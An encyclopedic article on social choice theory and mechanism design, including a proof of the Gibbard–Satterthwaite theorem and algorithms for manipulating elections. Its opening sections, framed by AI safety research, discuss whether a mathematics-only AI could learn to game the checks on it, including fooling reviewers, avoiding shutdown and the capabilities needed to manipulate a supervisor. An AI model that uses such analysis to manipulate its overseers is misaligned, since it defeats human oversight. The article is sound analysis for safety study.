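# What an AI learns about gaming institutions from social choice theory and mechanism design

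## Mathematics-only AI and the theory of manipulable institutions

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how a group turns its members' preferences or judgements into a collective decision. Mechanism design, a neighbouring branch of economic theory, studies the rules of auctions, markets, taxes and other procedures in which the participants know things that the organiser does not. Researchers in both fields have studied misreporting extensively, as when a voter ranks a strong rival candidate last to hurt that candidate's chances, or a supplier overstates costs to get a higher price. They have proved which rules reward misreporting and under what conditions a rule can avoid rewarding it.

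Some researchers have suggested training powerful AI systems only on science and mathematics as a safety measure, hoping that a system that learns little about people will be poor at deceiving them. But social choice theory and mechanism design are mathematics, so a system that studied only mathematics could still learn theorems about how voters and bidders exploit the rules they act under. It could perhaps apply them to the checks people place on it. How much the theorems would help depends on what else an agent needs to game a real institution.

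### STEM AI

The proposal is called STEM AI. Hubinger, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI safety, compared it with ten other plans in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). For each plan, he asked whether people would be content with a system that pursued the training objective (outer alignment), whether training produces a system that pursues it (inner alignment), whether a leading developer could train this way without losing its lead, and whether the finished system would do the work that people want from advanced AI.

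Under STEM AI, a developer trains a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering or mathematics, and uses transparency tools, which inspect the model's internal computations, to check that it is not reasoning about anything outside that domain. Hubinger expected a model without complex models of human behaviour to be much less able to trick people, but he did not claim that it would be unable to.

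Hubinger was also fairly pessimistic about the objective itself. He thought that, in the limit of training, the best STEM AIs would probably be malign, because they would acquire instrumental goals that set them at odds with humans. (The usual examples are gaining resources and avoiding shutdown, which help with almost any task.) The plan's safety therefore depends on the model never considering the world outside its sandbox. Hubinger pointed out that a model that considers only mathematics might create another model while solving a hard problem, and nothing guarantees that the second one stays inside the sandbox. He considered this a general problem with systems that learn how to learn, but an especially bad one for STEM AI.

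Hubinger suggested two possible fixes. A developer could try to stop the model from running any internal search for good outcomes, or could allow only "myopic" search, in which the model picks its output by a fixed standard and ignores the consequences. He hoped either condition would be easier to enforce in a system that doesn't model humans, because he thought a system that models agents is more likely to become an agent itself.

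A STEM AI might bring enormous benefits through protein folding or nanotechnology without any knowledge of people, but it could not help researchers align the next AI system, because its safety comes from not thinking about humans at all. Hubinger worried that it might speed up technology, including the technology for building other AIs, without improving the understanding of alignment.

### The case for leaving people out

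Hubinger took the reasons to avoid human models from *Thoughts on Human Models*, a post by Kumar and Garrabrant, two other MIRI-affiliated researchers. MIRI shared the post in its *February 2019 Newsletter* (2019). Kumar and Garrabrant used "human model" to mean an AI system's representation of how people think, choose or approve. They distinguished what people would want on reflection from the procedures people use to evaluate things, such as giving approval after a quick look. Human models capture the procedures, so a human model may predict very accurately whether people will say yes or no to a described outcome and still be a bad guide to whether the outcome is good.

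Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument concerns independent audits. Suppose engineers ask an advanced AI to design the mass transit system for a new city. They first test it on invented city data, and it produces sensible-looking designs with supporting metrics. If the system has no model of human approval, a design that looks good probably is good, because the system had little to draw on except knowledge of transit. If it does have such a model, some of the design's appeal may come from its fit to the reviewers' tastes. The reviewers can't easily distinguish that appeal from real quality, because they are using their own judgement to assess the design. Kumar and Garrabrant compared this with an exam, where a score is good evidence of what a student knows if the student learned the material, but becomes weaker evidence as it rises if the student drilled on past papers.

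They conceded that leaving out human models doesn't remove the problem, because engineers who reject flawed designs, debug and try again are also slowly selecting for designs whose flaws they miss. But they thought this pressure was much weaker, because it acts only between versions of a system, whereas a system with a human model can optimise against the reviewers every time it runs.

The other relevant argument is about manipulation. An AI system with a bug might try to hide its activity, break into secure computers or talk people into things. A good psychological model makes all of this easier, because the system can use it to infer what mistakes people will make and which loopholes they will overlook. Kumar and Garrabrant write that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space," meaning that a small error in building a system that models people could produce one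 that manipulates them.

Kumar and Garrabrant did not think that abstraction offers complete protection. A transit system is for human passengers, so it is hard to state the task without saying something about people. A collection of puzzles also carries some information about whoever designed it, and it carries more if the designer built the puzzles to encode human problems. Kumar and Garrabrant said that they did not intend their arguments to be decisive, and whether a developer could keep human models out of a capable system remains in dispute.

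### Strategic behaviour as mathematics

The leak they described consists of hints about people that a patient learner might piece together from material on other subjects. Social choice theory poses a different difficulty because it openly studies strategic behaviour.

Social choice theory has roots in mathematics, so a filter for social science would not catch it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the field's founders include Nicolas de Condorcet, who applied probability to majority decisions in 1785, and Charles Dodgson, the mathematician better known as Lewis Carroll. Kenneth Arrow, whose impossibility theorem launched the modern subject, drew partly on the theory of relations he had learned from the logician Alfred Tarski. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi, 2021) covers the mathematics and algorithms of voting for a master's programme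 in AI at the University of Groningen. Someone assembling a mathematics corpus who excluded all novels, news stories and chat logs would have no obvious reason to exclude notes like these.

One example of such material is *Misrepresentation of Preferences*, a teaching text by Bonanno, an economist at the University of California, Davis. It describes a committee of three voters who must choose one of three options, a, b or c. Each voter submits a ranking from best to worst, with no ties. If two or more voters rank the same option first, that option wins. If all three rank different options first, the committee chooses a, the default.

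The list of the three voters' rankings is a preference profile. Each voter has six possible rankings, so there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles. A social choice function is a rule that takes any profile and returns one winner. The committee's rule is such a function, and Bonanno writes it out in full as six tables of 36 cells.

Now suppose that Voter 1 truly prefers b to c and c to a. Voter 2 reports c, b, a and Voter 3 reports a, b, c. If Voter 1 reports honestly, the three top choices all differ and the default, a, wins, which is her worst outcome. If she instead reports c, a, b, then c has two first places and wins, which she prefers to a. A false report is called manipulation when it gets the reporter an outcome she truly prefers to the one an honest report would have produced.

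A rule is strategyproof if no participant can ever gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. Let f be the rule, Rᵢ voter i's true ranking, R₋ᵢ everyone else's reports and R′ᵢ any false ranking. The rule is strategyproof if voter i likes f(Rᵢ, R₋ᵢ) at least as much as f(R′ᵢ, R₋ᵢ), for every voter i and every choice of these rankings.

One profitable lie by one voter in one profile is enough to violate this standard. Bonanno gives a variant of the committee in which Voter 1's first place counts for 1.5 points and everyone else's for 1. Voter 1 can then never gain by lying, but the other two sometimes can, so the rule still fails. Under the original rule, by direct count, some voter can gain by lying in 36 of the 216 profiles, and all 36 are three-way splits. Failure of some kind is nearly unavoidable, because by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem any rule that accepts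 every possible ranking, always returns one winner and has at least three possible winners is either a dictatorship or open to manipulation.

Voting is one kind of mechanism. *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007), from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, explains that the economist Leonid Hurwicz defined a mechanism in 1960 as a game in which participants send messages and a fixed rule assigns an outcome to every collection of messages. On the committee, each message is a ranking and the outcome is an option. In an auction, each message is a bid and the outcome includes who pays what. Hurwicz later introduced the idea of incentive compatibility. A mechanism is incentive-compatible when honest reporting is each participant's best choice, under stated assumptions about the others.

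These arguments assume very little about people. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives the example of a piano sale. The seller, Erika, values the piano at x. She and a buyer name prices simultaneously, and if his is higher, they trade halfway between the two. If she asks for slightly more than x, she loses the sale only when the buyer's offer falls in the narrow gap between x and her asking price, and those sales would have earned her almost nothing. On every other sale she gets a better price. For a small increase e, the expected gain is roughly proportional to e and the expected loss to e², so some exaggeration always raises her expected profit. Erika's dishonesty follows from comparing these two quantities, without any assumption that she is greedy, bold or cunning.

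Some of this material comes in the form that a STEM AI would train on. Hubinger's plan calls for abstract problems, and Bonanno asks the reader, as an exercise, to show that Voter 3 can also gain by misrepresentation under the 1.5-point rule. This is an ordinary mathematics problem with a checkable answer, which is a false report of preferences that gets Voter 3 a better outcome.

The voter in these proofs is a ranking, not a model of a human. This voter has no habits, makes no mistakes on the ballot and can't be flattered, so someone who learned only from such proofs would know nothing about which arguments people find convincing or how carefully a reviewer reads. Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about loopholes requires both that the rules contain one and that the people in charge miss it. Their argument for avoiding human models is mostly about the people, but social choice theory is quite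 informative about whether the rules contain a loophole. There may also be an indirect risk. If modelling agents really does make a system more agent-like, as Hubinger suspected, it isn't clear why Erika the ideal bargainer should be safer to model than a real piano owner.

### What gaming an institution takes

Knowing that a rule has a weakness is not enough to profit from it. Profiting has four requirements: knowledge that a weakness exists, a procedure for finding it, the case facts, and the willingness and access to act. This division is this reference's own, not a standard one from the literature. Case facts are what an agent must know about a particular institution, such as its exact rules, its participants and what they are likely to report.

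The theorem implies that, in some profile, some voter on the committee can gain by lying. Voter 1 can find the lie easily because there are only five false rankings to try. The search could be much harder with dozens of candidates and thousands of ballots.

She is most likely to go wrong on the facts of the case. Her false ranking helped her because Voter 2 had put c on top. If he had put b on top, an honest ranking would have won her b, her favourite. The same false ranking would then have produced another three-way split and a win for a, the option she likes least. She cannot tell from the theorem which situation she is in.

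No amount of knowledge supplies willingness or access. Voter 1 might see the profitable lie and still vote honestly, and an outsider who sees it has no ballot to cast. An AI system would likewise need a goal that the manipulation serves and a way to influence the outcome, such as a vote, a bid, or a report that a supervisor will read and act on.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that human voters who have an incentive to vote strategically will not necessarily do so, because they would need detailed information about other people's preferences and enough computing power to work out the best false ranking. Voters generally have neither. Limited computing power is less of an obstacle for a capable AI system than for a human voter. The lack of information is where a system would most naturally use human models, to predict what the other participants will do.

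They aren't the only means. If Voter 1 has seen the other two ballots, she needs no theory of her colleagues, and published bids or past voting records might serve an AI just as well. When the institution is a human reviewer, though, case facts are harder to separate from a human model. The facts then include what the reviewer tends to approve, and a system that learned this from a long record of past decisions would have built the kind of approval predictor that Kumar and Garrabrant gave as their example of a human model.

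## The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and its proof

The Borda count, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, is a voting rule that awards candidates points according to their place on each ballot. With four candidates, a voter's first choice gets 3 points, the second gets 2, the third gets 1 and the last gets none. The candidate with the most points wins.

Suppose Voter 1's true ranking is A, B, C, D, and Voters 2 and 3 both truly rank the candidates B, A, C, D. If everyone reports honestly, A gets 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 points and B gets 2 + 3 + 3 = 8, so B wins. If Voter 1 instead reports A, C, D, B, A still has 7 points but B has only 6, so A wins. Voter 1 already ranked A first, so she helps A by moving its only serious rival below two candidates whom nobody favours. Of her 23 possible false rankings, only the two with A first and B last elect A outright.

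Borda knew that voters could misreport their preferences under his scheme. Shah, in slides for a computer science course at the University of Toronto, quotes his reply to critics as "My scheme is intended only for honest men!" But several voters can misreport at once. If Voters 2 and 3 bury A by reporting B, C, D, A while Voter 1 buries B, then B and C tie on 6 points, and A and D have 3 each. C might win on a coin toss, although all three voters prefer both A and B to C. In *Strategic Manipulation in Voting*, Endriss (2024) gives this danger as one reason to want a strategyproof rule, because the winner may not represent what the voters want when everyone misreports based on guesses about everyone else. Another reason Endriss gives is that voters shouldn't have to waste effort on guessing.

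Voting rules other than the Borda count can be manipulated too. Endriss gives a simplified version of the 2000 presidential election in Florida, where the candidate with the most first places wins. Bush is the first choice of 49% of voters, Gore of 40% and Nader of 11%, and all of Nader's supporters prefer Gore to Bush. If everyone votes honestly, Bush wins, but Nader's supporters can elect Gore by pretending that he is their favourite.

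### The theorem

In 1961, the philosopher Michael Dummett and the mathematician Robin Farquharson suspected that a voter could sometimes gain by voting insincerely under any voting procedure. Vlek (2009) recounts in the slides *Allan Gibbard* that they could prove a similar result only for a class of procedures they called majority games. Gibbard (1973) gave the general proof in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*.

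The economist Mark Satterthwaite had reached the same result independently in his doctoral thesis at the University of Wisconsin. According to WhyDoMath's *From Impossibility to Possibilities*, he couldn't publish the result as it stood in the thesis because a journal had already accepted Gibbard's paper. His 1975 article connected the result more closely to Arrow's impossibility theorem.

The theorem concerns a social choice function f with a finite set of alternatives and a finite group of voters, each of whom may submit any ranking. Chance plays no part in choosing the winner. The theorem is then:

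If at least three alternatives can win under f, and f is strategyproof, then f is a dictatorship.

A dictatorship here means that one particular voter's favourite among the possible winners always wins, whatever the other voters report. The converse, that nobody can gain by lying under a dictatorship, is easy to prove when rankings have no ties. The dictator gets her favourite by naming it, and nobody else can affect the result.

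The theorem applies only when at least three candidates can win, however many are on the ballot. It therefore doesn't cover a rule that collects rankings of ten candidates but always holds a majority vote between the same two, or one that elects the same candidate every time.

In the theorem, "manipulation" is a technical term for strategic misreporting and carries no moral judgement. Conitzer and Walsh (2016) use the word this way in their handbook chapter *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, and argue separately that misreporting can be undesirable.

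### A proof in five steps

Satterthwaite's own proof adds voters one at a time. Eichinger (2009), in *Mark Allen Satterthwaite*, explains the main idea for three alternatives. There are six possible rankings, so a rule for n + 1 voters amounts to six rules for n voters, one for each ranking the extra voter might submit. Bonanno's six tables for the three-voter committee are an example. If the larger rule is strategyproof, the six smaller ones must be too. Satterthwaite could therefore build every candidate rule from smaller strategyproof rules and discard those that the extra voter could manipulate, but he had very many cases to check.

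Reny (2001) gives a much shorter argument in *Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem*. He assumes that every alternative can win under some profile. This assumption loses little generality, because Satterthwaite had shown that under a strategyproof rule, alternatives that can never win don't affect the outcome.

The first step is to show that a strategyproof rule is monotonic. Suppose *a* wins at some profile, and some voters then change their rankings, but no voter moves another alternative from below *a* to above it. Monotonicity means that *a* still wins.

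To see why, we can change one voter's ranking at a time. Suppose a voter switches from ranking L to ranking L′, every alternative below a in L is still below a in L′, and the winner changes from a to b. L must rank a above b, since otherwise a voter whose true ranking is L would gain by reporting L′. L′ therefore also ranks a above b. But then a voter whose true ranking is L′ would gain by reporting L, because a would win instead of b. This contradicts the assumption that the rule is strategyproof.

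The second step is unanimity, which means that if every voter ranks a first, a wins. By assumption, a wins at some profile. If we move a to the top of every ballot in that profile, it still wins, because it has not fallen below any alternative on any ballot. We can then rearrange everything below a in any way, and a still wins for the same reason. So a wins at every profile where all the voters rank it first.

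The third step is to find a voter whose ballot changes the winner. We start with a profile in which every voter ranks a first and b last, so a wins by unanimity. We then raise b in Voter 1's ranking, one place at a time, until it is above a, and do the same for Voter 2, and so on. While b remains below a on the ballot being changed, monotonicity keeps a as the winner. When b overtakes a on that ballot, the winner must be either a or b. (If some third alternative c won after the swap, undoing the swap would not move c below any alternative, so by monotonicity c would have won before it too.) Once b is at the top of every ballot, b wins by unanimity. So there is some voter n for whom the winner changes from a to b when b overtakes a on n's ballot.

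The table shows the profiles in the rest of the proof for three alternatives. The argument is the same with more.

| Profile | Each voter before n | Voter n | Each voter after n | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b, a, c | a, b, c | a, c, b | a |
| 2 | b, a, c | b, a, c | a, c, b | b |
| 3 | b, c, a | b, a, c | c, a, b | b |
| 4 | b, c, a | a, b, c | c, a, b | a |
| 5 | c, b, a | a, c, b | c, a, b | a |
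| 6 | c, b, a | a, c, b | c, b, a | a |

Profiles 1 and 2 are the ones just before and after b moves above a on voter n's ballot. The fourth step removes every other voter's support for a and shows that a still wins.

In profile 3, a moves down on the other voters' ballots. Nothing moves from below b to above it, so b still wins. In profile 4, a moves back above b on voter n's ballot. Only a and b have changed places, so the winner is a or b. If b won at profile 4, it would also win at profile 1, because nothing moves from below b to above it between those two profiles. But a wins at profile 1, so a must win at profile 4.

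Profile 5 moves c above b on the ballots of voter n and everyone before n. Each voter still ranks the same alternatives above a, so a still wins. Profile 6 moves b above a for the voters after n, and again the winner can only be a or b. Every voter now ranks c above b. If b won, it would still win after c moved to the top of every ballot, because the same alternatives would rank above b. That would contradict unanimity, so a wins at profile 6, where voter n ranks it first and everyone else ranks it last.

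Any profile in which voter *n* ranks *a* first can be reached from profile 6 without any voter moving an alternative from below *a* to above it, because the other voters already rank *a* last in profile 6. So *a* wins whenever voter *n* ranks it first. Since *a* could have been any alternative, every alternative has a voter who can make it win by ranking it first. These must all be the same voter, because if one voter could impose *a* and another could impose *b*, a profile in which they ranked those alternatives first would have two winners. Voter *n* can therefore impose every alternative, and so is a dictator.

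The proof requires a third alternative only for profiles 5 and 6, where c prevents b from winning. With only two alternatives, the proof cannot continue past this step.

The proof can also expose the weakness of a particular rule, such as the Borda count. Suppose the three voters from the opening example all start by reporting A, C, D, B. If Voters 2 and 3 then raise B to first place, so that both report B, A, C, D, A still wins, 7 to 6. But if Voter 1 then raises B to second place, B wins, 8 to 7, even though Voter 1 still ranks A first. The Borda count is therefore not monotonic in the sense used in the proof. This last change takes Voter 1's ballot from A, C, D, B to A, B, C, D, which are the false and true rankings in the opening example.

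### How it relates to Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem is about rules that turn a profile into a ranking for the whole group. The first condition is that if every voter prefers x to y, the group ranking also has x above y. The second, "independence of irrelevant alternatives," is that the group's ranking of x against y depends only on how each voter ranks those two. With at least three alternatives, only a dictatorship satisfies both conditions.

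Demuynck (2026) points out in his lecture notes, *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem*, that a group often needs only a winner, not a complete ranking. Asking only for a winner does not avoid the impossibility. Reny prints proofs of Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem in parallel columns, using essentially the same profiles. The proof of Arrow's theorem uses independence where the proof above uses monotonicity.

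Gibbard originally proved the theorem using Arrow's. He took a strategyproof voting rule and built a group ranking from it. To compare x and y, he moved both to the top of every ballot, kept each voter's order between them, and ranked the winner above the other. He showed that this ranking satisfies all of Arrow's conditions other than the ban on dictators, so by Arrow's theorem it has a dictator. That voter is also a dictator under the voting rule.

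According to Eichinger, Satterthwaite thought that the link between Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem gave a new justification for Arrow's independence condition, which critics have often objected to and which can look merely technical. His reason was that building a group ranking that meets Arrow's conditions is equivalent to building a strategyproof voting procedure, so someone who wants honest ballots has a reason to care about independence. Barberà, Moreno and Nicolò, in *Weak pairwise justifiability as a common root*, derive both theorems from a single principle. Nipkow (2009), in *Social Choice Theory in HOL*, obtained the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem as a corollary of Arrow's in a machine-checked proof.

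### Gibbard's theorem for any procedure

Many procedures use inputs other than rankings, such as scores, approvals of several candidates, or offers made over many rounds of negotiation. Gibbard's 1973 paper covers all of these with the idea of a game form. Each player i chooses a strategy from a set Sᵢ, and a function g: S₁ × … × Sₙ → X assigns an outcome in X to every combination of strategies. A strategy can be a complete plan for every situation that might arise, so a game form can represent any procedure in which people's actions determine the outcome without chance.

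A game form specifies which actions are available but not which of them is honest, so Gibbard used dominance rather than defining manipulation as a false report. A strategy is dominant for a player if no other strategy would get her a better outcome, whatever the other players do. A game form is "straightforward" if every player has a dominant strategy whatever her preferences. Gibbard proved that every straightforward game form with at least three possible outcomes has a dictator, a player who can force any of those outcomes by choosing the right strategy.

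Approval voting shows how a voter's best ballot can depend on the other ballots. Each voter approves as many candidates as she likes, the candidate with the most approvals wins, and alphabetical order breaks ties. Suppose a voter prefers a to b and b to c, and there are two other voters. If one of them approves only b and the other approves a and b, she should approve only a. Then a and b tie at 2 and a wins, whereas b would win if she approved b as well. If instead one of the others approves only c and the other approves b and c, she should approve both a and b. Then b and c tie at 2 and b wins, whereas c would win if she approved only a.

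No single ballot is best in both cases. Neither ballot is dishonest, since she never approves a candidate while rejecting one she likes better. She has to guess how the others will vote even if she is unwilling to misstate her preferences.

The voting theorem follows quickly from the wider one. Under a strategyproof voting rule, an honest ranking is a dominant strategy for every voter, so the rule is a straightforward game form and must have a dictator if three or more alternatives can win. The wider theorem also covers ballots that the voting theorem does not, such as those with scores or several rounds, and shows that they cannot remove the need for strategy without a dictator. It applies to a hiring panel or a peer review with three possible verdicts, provided that the participants' actions fully determine the verdict and that they could have any preferences over it.

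### Ways around the theorem

A designer can avoid the theorem by giving up one of its conditions, most simply by offering only two options. A majority vote between two options is strategyproof, because a vote for the option you like less can only help it win. (Not every two-option rule is strategyproof. If a rule elects x only when an odd number of voters choose it, one more vote for x could defeat it.) The drawback is that someone must first narrow the choice to two, and that person may have more influence than any voter. If the group instead narrows the choice itself through a series of majority votes, the series as a whole has three or more possible outcomes, so Gibbard's theorem applies to it.

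Another way is to rule out some preferences. Endriss discusses the oldest example, single-peaked preferences, where the alternatives have a left-to-right order and a voter prefers x to y whenever x lies between y and her favourite. A committee choosing a legal drinking age might have such preferences, since someone who favours 21 will usually prefer 20 to 18.

With an odd number of voters and single-peaked preferences, the median rule is strategyproof. Each voter names a favourite, and the middle one wins. Suppose five committee members favour 16, 17, 18, 20 and 21, so the median is 18. The member who favours 20 can't raise it by naming 25, because 18 is still in the middle. If she names 17, the median falls to 17, which she likes less. The same argument applies to the members who favour less than 18, and the member who favours 18 already has what she wants.

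Averaging the five numbers would give members a reason to misreport. The average of the honest reports is 18.4, and the member who favours 21 could raise it to 20 by naming 29.

The median rule is also a reasonable way to choose, because under the same conditions its winner would beat or tie every other option in a direct majority vote. But it relies on the assumption that voters' preferences are single-peaked. Suppose three voters choose a low, medium or high budget, and one of them would rather fund a project fully or not at all, so she prefers high to low and low to medium. If the other two name low and medium, her honest report of high makes medium the median, which is her worst outcome. If she names low instead, she gets low. Her ballot doesn't reveal that her preferences are not single-peaked, because it contains only her favourite.

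Another way to avoid the theorem's conclusion is to let chance help decide the outcome. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977), Gibbard considered rules that turn voters' rankings into a lottery over the alternatives. Such a rule is strategyproof if no voter can raise her expected utility by misreporting her ranking, for any utilities consistent with her true ranking.

One example is random dictatorship, in which the organiser draws one ballot from a hat and elects its top alternative. You have no reason to lie, because your ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then you get whatever you put first. Another is to draw two alternatives at random and elect the one that more voters rank higher. In the opening Borda election, random dictatorship elects B with probability 2/3 and A with probability 1/3. The second rule elects B with probability 1/2, A with probability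 1/3 and C with probability 1/6. C wins if the organiser draws C and D, even though every voter prefers both A and B to C.

Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule of this kind is a probability mixture of rules in which only one voter's ballot has any effect and rules in which only two fixed alternatives can win. If there are at least three alternatives and the rule must never elect one when every voter prefers the same other alternative, only random dictatorship remains, possibly with unequal chances for different voters.

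Random dictatorship treats voters fairly if every ballot is equally likely to be drawn, but it never selects a compromise that is nobody's favourite. Suppose two voters have opposite favourites, each worth 1 to the voter who likes it and 0 to the other, and a compromise is worth 0.9 to both. Drawing a ballot gives each voter an expected value of only 0.5. Gibbard showed that if a rule must also avoid lotteries that everyone would trade for some other lottery, only an ordinary dictatorship is strategyproof.

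He called such mixtures "grossly defective" as a way of making community decisions. Still, a small random component might be tolerable if the alternative is constant strategic voting, and Gibbard's proof doesn't settle which is worse.

The remaining way to escape the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is to allow several winners. The theorem assumes that a voting rule always returns one winner, which might seem artificial because, as Endriss observes, hardly any natural rule does so without a tie-breaking rule. But if a rule returns a set of winners, it isn't obvious when a voter has gained by lying, because she may have to compare sets such as {a, c} and {b}. John Duggan and Thomas Schwartz addressed this problem in 2000. In Endriss's presentation of their theorem, an optimist judges a set by its best member and a pessimist by its worst.

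The Duggan–Schwartz theorem applies to rules with at least three alternatives, each of which can be the only winner at some profile. If neither optimists nor pessimists can ever gain by lying under such a rule, some voter's favourite is always among the winners. That voter is a much weaker kind of dictator. For example, a rule could let every alternative that at least one voter ranks first win. Neither optimists nor pessimists can then gain by lying, and every voter's favourite is always among the winners.

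In the Borda election, that rule returns A and B and leaves the group to choose between them. Gibbard had already argued that it makes no sense to ask whether a rule with ties is manipulable without considering how people break them. If they draw lots, his theorem on chance applies. If a chair chooses, the chair is another player, and Gibbard's theorem on game forms applies to the whole procedure.

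Payments can also help, because assuming that everybody prefers to pay less already restricts the preferences that participants may have.

### What a would-be manipulator learns

Suppose someone who wants to exploit an election learns that its rule satisfies the theorem's conditions and has no dictator. She can infer that at some profile some voter could gain by submitting a false ranking, but not which profile it is, whether she is that voter, or what ranking she should submit.

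The theorem doesn't establish how common manipulable profiles are. In Bonanno's committee there are 36 of them out of 216, but the theorem would also hold for a rule that had one among billions. Separate results are needed to determine how often manipulation is possible and how hard it is to compute. Vlek describes a manipulable rule as one where nobody can guarantee that manipulation won't happen, which doesn't mean that people are always in a position to do it.

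The proof is more helpful than the theorem alone because a patient reader can apply it to a particular rule and find an exploitable profile, as with the Borda count above. An AI trained only on mathematics could presumably do this too. But the person applying the proof chooses all the ballots, which a voter can't do.

Whether a false ballot helps a voter depends on what the other voters report, as it did on Bonanno's committee. If Voters 2 and 3 had both reported B, C, D, A in the opening Borda election, Voter 1's false ballot would have turned a win for B, her second choice, into a tie between B and C.

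Withholding information about the other ballots is sometimes enough to protect a rule from manipulation. Suppose each voter lies only when a false ballot would help her in at least one situation consistent with what she knows and hurt her in none. Under the veto rule, each voter names one alternative to reject, and the alternative with the fewest rejections wins. The theorem implies that this rule is manipulable, but these voters never lie if they know only which alternative is going to win. Endriss describes positive results like this one as limited so far.

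## Finding a profitable false ballot

A voter who knows the voting rule and everyone else's ballots can find a profitable false ballot, if there is one, by checking every ballot she could submit. She works out who would win under each and submits one that elects the possible winner she likes best. With m candidates, there are m! = m × (m − 1) × … × 1 possible rankings to check. Five candidates give 120 rankings, and ten give 3,628,800, which a computer can still check quickly. Twenty give about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, which would take a computer about 77,000 years at a million rankings a second.

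Finding a profitable false ballot is therefore easy for a computer when a committee has five options. Under many common rules it remains easy with a long list of candidates, because there is a much faster method.

### A greedy algorithm

The method comes from Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*. They asked whether a voter who knows all the other ballots can make a chosen candidate, c, win. Their algorithm fills in her ballot from the top:

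1. Put c first.
2. Look for a remaining candidate who could take the next place without stopping c from winning.
3. If there is one, put that candidate there and go back to step 2 for the place below. If there is none, stop and report that no ballot elects c.

The voter runs this procedure for each candidate she prefers to the one who would win if she voted honestly, starting with her favourite. If every run fails, she has no profitable false ballot.

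In the Borda election from the last section, Voters 2 and 3 both report B, A, C, D, which gives A 4 points, B 6, C 2 and D 0. Voter 1 wants A to win outright, so she puts A first, which brings it to 7. Second place is worth 2 points and would bring B to 8, so she puts C there, which brings C to only 4. Third place is worth 1 point and would bring B level with A, so she puts D there and B last. Her ballot is therefore A, C, D, B, the same false ballot that elected A before.

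Bartholdi and colleagues proved that the algorithm always finds a winning ballot, if one exists, under any rule that meets two conditions. First, the rule must give each candidate a score and elect the candidate with the highest score. Second, a candidate's score must not fall when the manipulator changes her ballot, as long as she still ranks that candidate above everyone it was above before.

To prove this, suppose the algorithm gets stuck with several candidates still unplaced, although some other ballot would elect c. Let u be the unplaced candidate ranked highest on that other ballot. If the algorithm put u in the next free place, only the other unplaced candidates would be below u, and they are all below u on the other ballot too. So u's score would be no higher than under the other ballot, and c's would be no lower, because c is at the top. Since c beats u under the other ballot, c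 would also beat u here, so the algorithm could have placed u.

With twenty candidates, the algorithm tests at most 190 placements for each candidate the voter might want to elect. It works for plurality (the candidate with the most first places wins) and the Borda count. It also works for two rules based on head-to-head contests: Copeland's method, which scores each candidate by wins minus losses, and maximin, which elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head result is best. The algorithm still works when these rules are combined, as in Bartholdi and colleagues' example of adding a third of the Borda score, a fifth of the Copeland score and two-sevenths of the maximin score.

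### Rules that defeat it

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees that a profitable lie exists somewhere, but a voting rule might still be safe in practice if nobody could find the lie in time. Bartholdi and colleagues looked for such a rule as a defence against manipulation, and found one in chess tournaments. "Second-order Copeland" breaks ties under Copeland's method by adding up the scores of the opponents that each tied candidate has beaten. Ranking a favourite first may help its rivals, because the favourite's higher score counts towards the total of every rival that beat it.

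They proved that manipulating this rule is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but no known algorithm is guaranteed to find one in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Such an algorithm for one NP-complete problem could be adapted to solve all the others, and most computer scientists believe none exists because decades of searching have failed to find one.

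Their proof encodes a logic problem as an election. The manipulator's ballot decides only a set of tied head-to-head contests, each between two candidates who represent a statement and its negation. Each of c's serious rivals has beaten three of these candidates and will catch up with c only if all three win their remaining contests. The manipulator must therefore decide the contests so that, for every rival, at least one of those three candidates loses. With n contests there are 2ⁿ ways to decide them, and finding one that works is a form of satisfiability, a problem already known to be NP-complete.

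Single transferable vote is better known than second-order Copeland, which is obscure outside chess. Irish voters choose their president by single transferable vote, and Australians their House of Representatives. When there is one seat, the rule is also called instant runoff. If no candidate has a majority of first places, the one with the fewest is eliminated, and each ballot for that candidate passes to the next remaining candidate listed on it. This repeats until someone has a majority. As Walsh (2010) recounts in *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting*, Bartholdi and Orlin proved in 1991 that manipulating the rule is NP-hard even for one voter, meaning it is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems.

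A small example shows why the greedy algorithm fails here. Suppose 17 voters have given A seven first places, B five and C five. B's supporters rank A second, and C's supporters rank B second. If two candidates tie for last place, the one later in the alphabet drops out. An eighteenth voter wants A to win. If she ranks A first, B and C tie on five, C drops out, and B beats A by 10 votes to 8. If she ranks C first and A second, C has six votes and B drops out instead. B's five votes go to A, who beats C by 12 to 6.

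The voter gets A elected by ranking someone else first. The greedy algorithm starts by putting A at the top, finds no way to complete the ballot so that A wins, and wrongly reports that A can't win. With three candidates, the voter could try all six ballots. With many candidates, each elimination affects the next, and the best ballot may have to save several weak candidates from elimination, one after another.

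Finding a profitable false ballot under the Borda count is computationally easy for one manipulator but NP-hard for two who must coordinate. Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues (2011) proved the hardness result in *Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation*. Betzler, Niedermeier and Woeginger also proved it in *Unweighted Coalitional Manipulation under the Borda Rule Is NP-Hard*, and showed that three other ballots are enough to make the problem hard.

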